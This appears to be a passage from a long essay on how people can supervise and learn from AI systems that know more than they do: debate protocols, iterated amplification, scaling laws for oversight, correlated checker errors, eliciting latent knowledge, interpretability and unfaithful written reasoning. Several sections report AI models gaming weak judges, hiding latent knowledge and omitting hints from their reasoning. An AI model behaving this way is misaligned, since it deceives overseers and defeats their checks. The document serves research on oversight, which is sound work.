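Opaque reliability can also be enough without checking each result separately, if the system has a long record on similar cases and people soon learn how each one turned out. Airlines reroute planes every day based on weather forecasts that no pilot could reproduce, and forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. The record has to be longer when errors are more serious, which is how Humphreys's objection applies in practice. Opaque reliability is not enough for claims about effects that take decades to appear, or about reforms that a country can try only once. These claims need evidence besides the system's record, such as an explanation people can examine or a small trial they can stop.

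Even a very reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* argues that doctors can be justified in believing a reliable medical AI system without being justified in acting on its advice. A system might correctly predict that chemotherapy would give a patient four more months, but she may prefer to spend the time she has at home. Similarly, a match from a face-recognition program with an excellent record is a good reason for a detective to find out where the suspect was that night, but it isn't enough for a jury to convict him without other evidence.

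## Can people supervise AI systems that know more than they do?

A track record is only useful if somebody can tell which answers were right. Weather forecasters can check a forecast by waiting a day. But if an AI system that knows more than any available doctor recommends a treatment for a rare cancer, perhaps nobody can tell whether the advice was good, even afterwards. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that would let people judge such answers, usually with help from other AI systems.

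The term "scalable oversight" originally referred to the problem of supervising AI with too little time to check all its work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Its owner would recognise a mistake at once, but she doesn't have time to inspect every bin. By 2022 researchers were more worried that supervisors would know too little to judge the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. It also reported an encouraging first result, in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on test questions than either the people or the assistant did alone.

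Judges also shape the systems they judge, because developers train many AI systems by rewarding answers that a judge approves. If the judge can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training rewards both, and the system gets better at sounding right.

### Splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, considered tasks that are too big for one person to judge, such as setting economic policy. One of their examples is a hundred-page design document and the question of what the largest risks are. Their method, iterated amplification, would work like this:

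1. A person who can't take in the whole document splits the question into smaller ones, such as what could go wrong in each chapter.
2. Copies of the AI system answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the system to give the combined answer directly, without any splitting.
4. The person starts again on harder questions, with the improved system as her assistant.

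At first the system's answers are useless and the person does all the work. The system then learns to answer questions she could answer alone, then questions that split into those, and so on. If every question splits into five, a system that has learned ten levels of splitting imitates a team that has answered nearly ten million small questions. The system's only guidance comes from how the person divides the questions and combines the answers, and nobody tells it whether a final answer was correct.

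Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 links. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program, not a person, split the questions, and every puzzle had an exact answer. The experiment shows that the training works when the task can be split, but it didn't test whether people can split real tasks.

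Some tasks are hard to split up. Chapter 3 of the document might specify a pump and chapter 9 a valve that are each safe alone but dangerous together, and an assistant who read only one of those chapters would not report a problem. The person could ask about every pair of pages, and AI systems could easily check all 4,950 pairs in a hundred-page document. But some accidents, like the one at Three Mile Island, involve more than two faults, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five of the hundred pages.

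### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge picks one winner, the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a system by having it debate copies of itself. Once trained, it could answer questions without a debate.

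In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge could easily have chosen wrongly at either earlier stage. She doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to mention what the other left out.

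Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may depend on the subject. They ran one small test, in which the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time without a debate and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

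### One note out of 1,024

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many patients in a drug trial suffered liver damage. The record contains 1,024 doctors' notes, one for each patient, and she has time to read only a few. Alice says 37 patients had liver damage, but the true number is 38 because she left out patient 700. Bob says 37 is wrong. Alice must then say how many cases are in each half of the record, and Bob must choose the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They repeat this with that half until one note is left.

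| Notes in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Notes Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 37 | 20 and 17 | 513–1,024 |
| 513–1,024 | 17 | 8 and 9 | 513–768 |
| 513–768 | 8 | 5 and 3 | 641–768 |
| 641–768 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 641–704 |
| Five more rounds | | | 699–700 |
| 699–700 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 700 |

The regulator checks that Alice's figures add up in each round and then reads note 700, which records that the patient's skin turned yellow, tests confirmed liver damage, and the doctor stopped the drug. Alice counted no cases there, so she loses. She couldn't have avoided losing by answering differently, because if a total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong too. If she had told the truth and Bob had objected anyway, he would have ended up challenging a note she had counted correctly.

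Irving and colleagues used the same method for counting prime numbers, but a debate doesn't have to split the question in half each time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a company's software. The critic says a certain function gives the wrong result, and the two sides narrow the dispute to one step, then to how a library behaves, and finally to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

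### The debate theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE, while a judge who only checks a proposed answer is limited to problems in NP. Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE, but they work by having the checker put random questions to a single prover, whereas a debate judge relies on a rival debater to expose lies.

If q is the question, H is the rule the judge uses, and x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on are the statements, Alice can win the debate when

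∃x<sub>1</sub> ∀x<sub>2</sub> ∃x<sub>3</sub> … H(q, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, …) = 1.

This means that Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a reply to each of Bob's statements, so that the judge's rule gives the verdict "yes" whatever Bob says. Logicians had already shown that every problem in PSPACE has this form. A modest computer can apply the rule, and the number of statements grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

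The judge needs to read surprisingly little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation built from simple logical steps, each combining two yes-or-no values. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. With 2<sup>20</sup> steps (about a million), the judge needs 20 bits to find the step Bob chose and three more for its two inputs and its output. At Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second, she could read all 23 bits in just over two seconds.

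The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies an exact rule without error. In practice, the debaters must also be unable to forge the evidence, such as the doctors' notes. No real debate meets all these conditions, and Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy. They didn't expect AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE, but hoped that a judge's limits would not hold the systems back.

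### Errors that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about the liver patients because he always knew which half contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debaters often don't know this. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

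They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors except itself. She picks some smaller number X and says that there are no such factors below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without learning something about where the factors are. If the judge follows a random branch of Alice's argument to the end, the judge will almost certainly find a true statement.

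Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust that trick, but the false arguments about physics looked much like honest ones. To build such a false argument, a debater combines many plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. If ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. But neither she nor her opponent knows which ones are false.

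The judge can't just believe Bob when he says that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct one. Spot checks don't help much either, because they usually miss rare errors. The debaters also can't always write everything out for her. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write in a form that people can judge.

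Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument from a debate only if it is small enough for the debaters to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

### Making Alice find the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and no longer has to say which step is wrong. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins.

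In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could give each of Alice's two statements a 50 percent chance of being true. Her conclusion needs both to be true, so his estimates give it at most a 50 percent chance. Alice can't say which estimate is too low, because she doesn't know where the factors are either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she does. This addresses the problem Barnes and Christiano found. But the proof still depends on people judging the smallest questions correctly, and it gives an honest Alice a weaker guarantee. She is sure to win only if she can split her claim into parts she can solve and the argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion.

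A long chain of reasoning can easily fail the second condition. Suppose a correct argument needs all 100 of its steps. Bob gives each step a 99 percent chance of being right, which is so close to the truth that Alice can hardly object. If the steps are independent, her conclusion has only a 37 percent chance of being right, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safe if Alice claims that a new drug works, but not if she claims that it is poisonous.

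The condition was also hard to state correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

### Which debates have helped?

The first clear success came with human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly students from New York University's debate team to argue about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented one. Other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser, but the difference disappeared when the AI model GPT-4 did the arguing.

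*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later found that debate also helped when the debaters were AI systems, again with a judge who couldn't see the text. Debaters in these studies helped partly by showing the judge evidence she lacked. Supervising a more capable AI system is often harder, because the judge has all the evidence but can't interpret it.

Two later studies asked people about facts they might be wrong about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology. Its five experiments included 507 people in total, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The researchers also tried AI models as judges.

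| Subject | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge hadn't read | People | 74% (one adviser) | 84% | Michael and colleagues |
| COVID-19 | People | 63% (before the debate) | 70% | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* |
| Science and technology | People | 41% (before the debate) | 58% | Carro and colleagues |
| Science and technology | GPT-5.2 | 85% (before the debate) | 90% | Carro and colleagues |
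| Science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% (before the debate) | 79% | Carro and colleagues |

The gain from 41 to 58 percent is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would have scored 50 percent. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Still, a single adviser didn't help at all, so the gain seems to have come from adding a second debater. The best human result, 65 percent, came from a weighted vote among several judges. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

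The style of an argument can also sway people, whether or not its conclusion is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories, some with one side's arguments rewritten in a more manipulative style. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training a system to win debates would reward it for finding such styles.

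Looking things up doesn't reliably protect people from an AI system's mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

When the judge is an AI model, the results depend on how it uses the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the improvement came from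 one round of criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and again found that debate helps only if the judge is capable enough.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong answers approved. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with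 the critic. This is probably more useful than the higher peak, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the team had to limit the length of the critic's replies, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every debate by being long-winded.

Debate has helped most where the judge can check something specific, such as a quotation or a line of code. These experiments all used questions with known answers because researchers needed them to score the judges. They therefore provide little evidence about whether debate would help a minister choose an economic policy.

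### When the gap is large

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how supervision fails as the supervised system gets further ahead. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the supervisor has a rating of S at some task and the system has a rating of A, the supervisor succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(A − S)/400</sup>).

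Researchers had AI models play four games against each other and estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points higher. The supervisor would catch a liar in the party game Mafia 13.5 percent of the time, find a fault hidden in a program 10.0 percent of the time, and contain an AI system in a simulated crisis 9.4 percent of the time. As a judge of debates, it would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

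These estimates already allow for intermediate supervisors. A person might supervise a slightly more capable system, which supervises a more capable one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a task favours supervisors, so that they succeed ten times out of eleven against a system of their own ability and half the time against one 400 points ahead. By the formula, the options are:

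| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 points | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |

One intermediate supervisor helps in this case, but further ones do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, but they may not. If the first AI supervisor learned to overlook a certain kind of error, it may well train the next one to overlook it too.

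The games were simplified, the models role-played deception because they were instructed to, and newer models would get different scores. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular system today, but the trade-off between fewer steps and smaller gaps doesn't depend on them.

### A second opinion from a similar mind

Human judges won't have time for every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict their verdicts. Much of the supervision would then consist of AI systems checking other AI systems. A second AI checker costs little to add, but its value depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If each checker misses a share m of false claims, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that they both miss is

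m<sup>2</sup> + ρm(1 − m).

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of false claims. Out of 10,000 false claims, the first checker lets 1,000 through. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, only 100 get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.25, the number rises to 325. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 1,000 get through, and the second check only adds false confidence.

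The middle figure is the most realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 among 15 AI models, and pairs of them jointly accepted 13.3 percent of false claims. It also describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing whether a claim is true. A tester asks two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept the claim and its opposite, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

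*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or basic design, so checking a model with one from another company should help. But it also found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported the same trend and warned that people are likely to rely more on AI checkers just as the checkers' mistakes become more alike. Even a different kind of AI system may make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that one repeated nearly all of the other's confident errors, so combining them gained little.

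Using a variety of AI models as judges still seems worthwhile. When Carro and colleagues had groups of identical AI judges discuss a debate, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In groups of different models, the opposite was true.

### What the laboratories use

According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, having one language model check another's output is a default tool of AI oversight. More elaborate methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production, though some laboratories may be using them without disclosing it.

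People also have little evidence for choosing between supervision methods. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two alternatives. In recursive reward modelling, layers of AI evaluators supervise one another, with human judgment at the top. The other method uses a trained model to check each step of a system's reasoning, and has worked mainly in mathematics and programming. According to the survey, it is too early to rank the three for AI systems that act on their own, because much of what these systems do has no steps with clearly right answers.

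People can at least test debate before using it. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A hospital could run both checks on old cases in which the right diagnosis eventually became clear. It would then have to decide how far to trust the results for patients whose illnesses no doctor has been able to diagnose.

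## Can people learn what AI systems have discovered?

Suppose an AI system identifies a rare disease that a patient's doctors couldn't, and a tissue sample confirms it. The doctors can now treat that patient, but if they don't know what evidence pointed to the disease, they can't recognise it in the next patient, teach students what to look for, or notice when the system confuses it with something else. Mathematicians are in a similar position when a computer has verified a theorem that nobody can explain.

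The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the job of mathematicians is to help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that. He thought people were uneasy about Appel and Haken's computer proof mainly because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it. In the 1970s Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than others could absorb them, and within a few years most other researchers had left the subject. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining how he thought, and that field grew.

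On 3 September 2026, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, then still open, would similarly spoil it as a source of further advances. Mathematicians hoped that solving the problem would give them new ideas. The answer itself would hardly change what forecasters do, because they already know from experience how well their simulations of fluids work. OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September.

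### From a first proof to the right one

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. Somebody has to find a proof, verify it, and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it by understanding it and using it in their own work. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, they restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to related results, and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". For example, Archimedes needed an ingenious argument to find the area under a parabola, but a student can now do it in one line because later mathematicians turned arguments like his into calculus.

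AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao thinks it can help least with the last stage, canonicalization, which requires broad agreement among mathematicians. He considers this stage the most valuable. AI systems also depend on it, since they learned mathematics from the textbooks it produced.

Tao says that AI-written explanations often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. He expects them to improve, but thinks an explanation can also be too polished. When people write up a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark usually shows the reader which parts were hard and where to slow down. As a young man, Tao worked through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, filling the margins with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. His criticism of current AI prose is fair, though an editor could ask an AI system to mark the steps it had failed at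 most often.

Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. That seems right if "incomplete" means there is still work to do, but the lack of an explanation doesn't make the theorem any less certain. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs. Mathematicians call an argument motivated if the reader can see why someone would try each step.

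### The Riemann proof after two weeks

On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, Tao ranked it last of three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The top-ranked result, about the Euler fluid equations, had both a readable proof and a Lean version, while Alpöge's had only a Lean version.

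People then began to work out what it says. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory sets an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes. The limit holds throughout some long stretches of numbers, such as from ten thousand to a million, and there are stretches like this as far out as anyone cares to look.
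2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, the sum would break the limit somewhere in those stretches. So it has no such zero.
3. The zeros that Riemann's conjecture covers are arranged symmetrically around the line where the real part is ½. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses long chains of theta lifts. Each lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum up to a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

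The guides for human readers mostly explain the other two steps. Rubinstein's AI-written guide derives the limit on the prime sum from the thirteen statements it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it needs. McBurnett lists two more attempts: a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted with Claude, that states which steps it assumes without proof, and Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof. So mathematicians can now explain why the limit on the sum would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but these guides don't yet fully explain why the limit holds.

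There are signs of progress beyond the guides. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to relatives of the zeta function, assuming three published theorems. Using a method elsewhere is usually good evidence that somebody understands it, but less so when an AI system may have done much of the work. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

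Two weeks is also a short time. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in papers that people could read, and other mathematicians still needed about three years to write out full accounts of it.

### A counterexample explained in a day

People understood another AI discovery of 2026 almost immediately. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture says that if, around every point, inputs close enough together always give different outputs, then no two inputs anywhere give the same output.

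On 20 July Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It turns three numbers, x, y and z, into these three:

- (1 + xy)<sup>3</sup>z + y<sup>2</sup>(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)<sup>2</sup>z + 3xy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x<sup>2</sup>y − x<sup>3</sup>z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. A slightly longer calculation shows that nearby inputs never give the same output. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check of the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof language like Lean.

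The calculation shows that the example works but makes it look like an unlikely coincidence. About 1,300 terms could have appeared in the final expression, and all of them vanish, although the map has at most 360 coefficients to adjust. The next day Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), which removes most of the mystery by using a geometric explanation that others had already found.

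The explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. There are three ways to split (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a single factor and a pair, depending on which factor stands alone. A map that multiplies a single factor by a pair therefore gives the same output for three different inputs. But changing the product very slightly moves its roots, 1, 2 and 3, only slightly. It's still possible to tell which root belonged to the single factor, so two nearby inputs can't give the same product. An extra condition keeps the roots apart and rules out trivial variations, such as doubling one factor and halving the other.

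This map has both properties that the conjecture says can't occur together. However, its inputs form a curved space, and the conjecture is about ordinary space. Tao showed by calculation that one slice of the curved space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

The discovery was easier to understand than the Riemann proof because it is short and combines old ideas. No mathematician had thought of combining them this way, but any mathematician could follow the combination once they saw it.

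Weinreich is less impressed in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). He compares mathematicians who use AI both to find and to explain results to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice will win one game or draw both, but he is only a messenger. Weinreich says that Tao's digestion was also a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao disclosed only that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. He also reworked part of the argument to suit his background and pointed out the step he couldn't explain, which a messenger would find hard to do.

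Weinreich argues more broadly that people understand best what they have written themselves. This is probably true of most people, and it counts against letting AI systems write all the explanations. But mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from other people's books.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The Jacobian counterexample came with a formula, whereas AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, gives only moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from the program and teach them to people.

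AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, which it uses to estimate who is winning and choose a move. The researchers looked for positions in which AlphaZero's search had produced a good line of play and a clearly worse one. They then searched for a weighted combination of the numbers that was higher throughout the good line than throughout the worse one. They treated each combination as a possible concept, something AlphaZero detects and plays towards.

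They kept only the candidates that were new and teachable. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the patterns in the network's numbers for AlphaZero's own games with those for games between strong human players, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns described it better. To test whether it was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, and trained it on some examples. They kept the concept if this version then did better on other positions of the same kind than a version trained on random positions.

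Four of the world's leading grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's concepts. Each first looked for the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in positions that used the same concepts, and finally tried a new set. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four did better on the final set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each grandmaster saw only about 12 to 16 positions at each stage, so the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. Even if they had learned nothing and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there was a one-in-sixteen chance that all four would improve. The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions, so some of the gain could have come from warming up or from an easier final set. It also didn't measure whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or won more games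 with them.

The experiment is still encouraging, because it shows that researchers can find a candidate idea inside a network without knowing what it is and present it in a form experts may learn from. The researchers suggested that AlphaZero's ideas differ from human ones largely in how much weight they give to familiar principles, such as the value of a piece. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether there are concepts people can never learn. Chess also made the work easier, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that the researchers could treat its moves as correct. A biologist who extracted a concept from a network that predicts diseases would still have to find out whether the concept was true.

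### The diamond in the vault

Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for hiding what it had learned or for pleasing a listener. It is harder to learn from a system that answers questions but doesn't report something it has learned. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and robotic arms. The system predicts what the cameras will show if it carries out a plan, and a person approves the plan if the diamond is still there at the end of the predicted footage. But a thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. The system may well have worked out that the diamond will be gone, because it has to model the thief and the screen to predict the footage.

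The owner could try asking the system whether the diamond is still there. She would train it to answer using cases where she knows the truth. The system could learn to do well on these cases either by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would say.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Answer a person would give |
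|---|---|---|---|
| No thief comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a screen | A picture of the diamond | No | Yes |

If the training includes only the first two cases, both methods score perfectly, and the owner can't tell which one the system has learned. If the training also includes the third case and she labels it wrongly, it rewards the system for giving the false answer. More training on her labels makes this worse.

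Christiano and his co-authors considered many possible remedies, such as favouring the simplest way of answering, and for each described a situation in which it could fail. Nobody has found a method that provably works in every case, but experiments suggest that the problem is sometimes manageable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Even then, a simple program that read the models' internal activity could often distinguish true statements from false ones. By one measure, it recovered 89 percent of what the false answers had concealed, or 75 percent when the questions were harder than those it was trained on. But the researchers had planted the mistakes themselves and knew the right answers, whereas the owner of the vault does not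 know them.

### What researchers can find in a network

Interpretability research aims to read a system's internal activity, and its methods can now show roughly how a network does some simple tasks. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. That explanation would help a child learn to add, but it didn't describe what the network had done.

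*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reviews other findings. One group identified a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. Removing it made a model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. Another group found that some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which they use to work out, for example, which day comes four days after Friday. A newer method trains one network to describe internal activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A closer reconstruction indicates that the description preserved more information.

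In most of this work, researchers search the network for something people already have a word for, such as refusal or truth. Pierucci and colleagues point out that such a search will mainly find human concepts. They ask whether models also use what they call xeno-representations, distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. This goes further than suggesting that an AI system might have ideas nobody had thought of, because people can often understand such ideas once they see them, as they did with the Jacobian counterexample.

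Pierucci and colleagues base part of their case on a counting argument. In principle, a single endless list could contain every finite description. But the mathematician Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every property that the members of an infinite set might have. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states would therefore have no description. The argument is valid but shows very little about real models, because they have a finite number of states and most of these properties would be useless to them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of these properties, and they propose ways to test for this.

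Their most useful point is that people can locate a concept without being able to interpret it. Researchers might learn when a pattern is active and how suppressing it changes the model's behavior, but not what it represents. That could still help with oversight. An engineer could set an alarm for a pattern that usually comes before a dangerous action, much as a doctor can act on a blood marker that predicts heart attacks even if no one knows what the marker does. But she would be relying on the pattern's track record, and she wouldn't know when the alarm was about to stop working.

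### Reasoning in words

Most people who want to know how an AI system reached an answer read what it wrote. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it can be a good way to learn. For example, a student who reads a model's work on a physics problem may see which law to apply and why.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer. In 2023 Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the next question, even when it was wrong, and justified it with arguments that never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Those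 models are now old, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what the most capable systems are doing.

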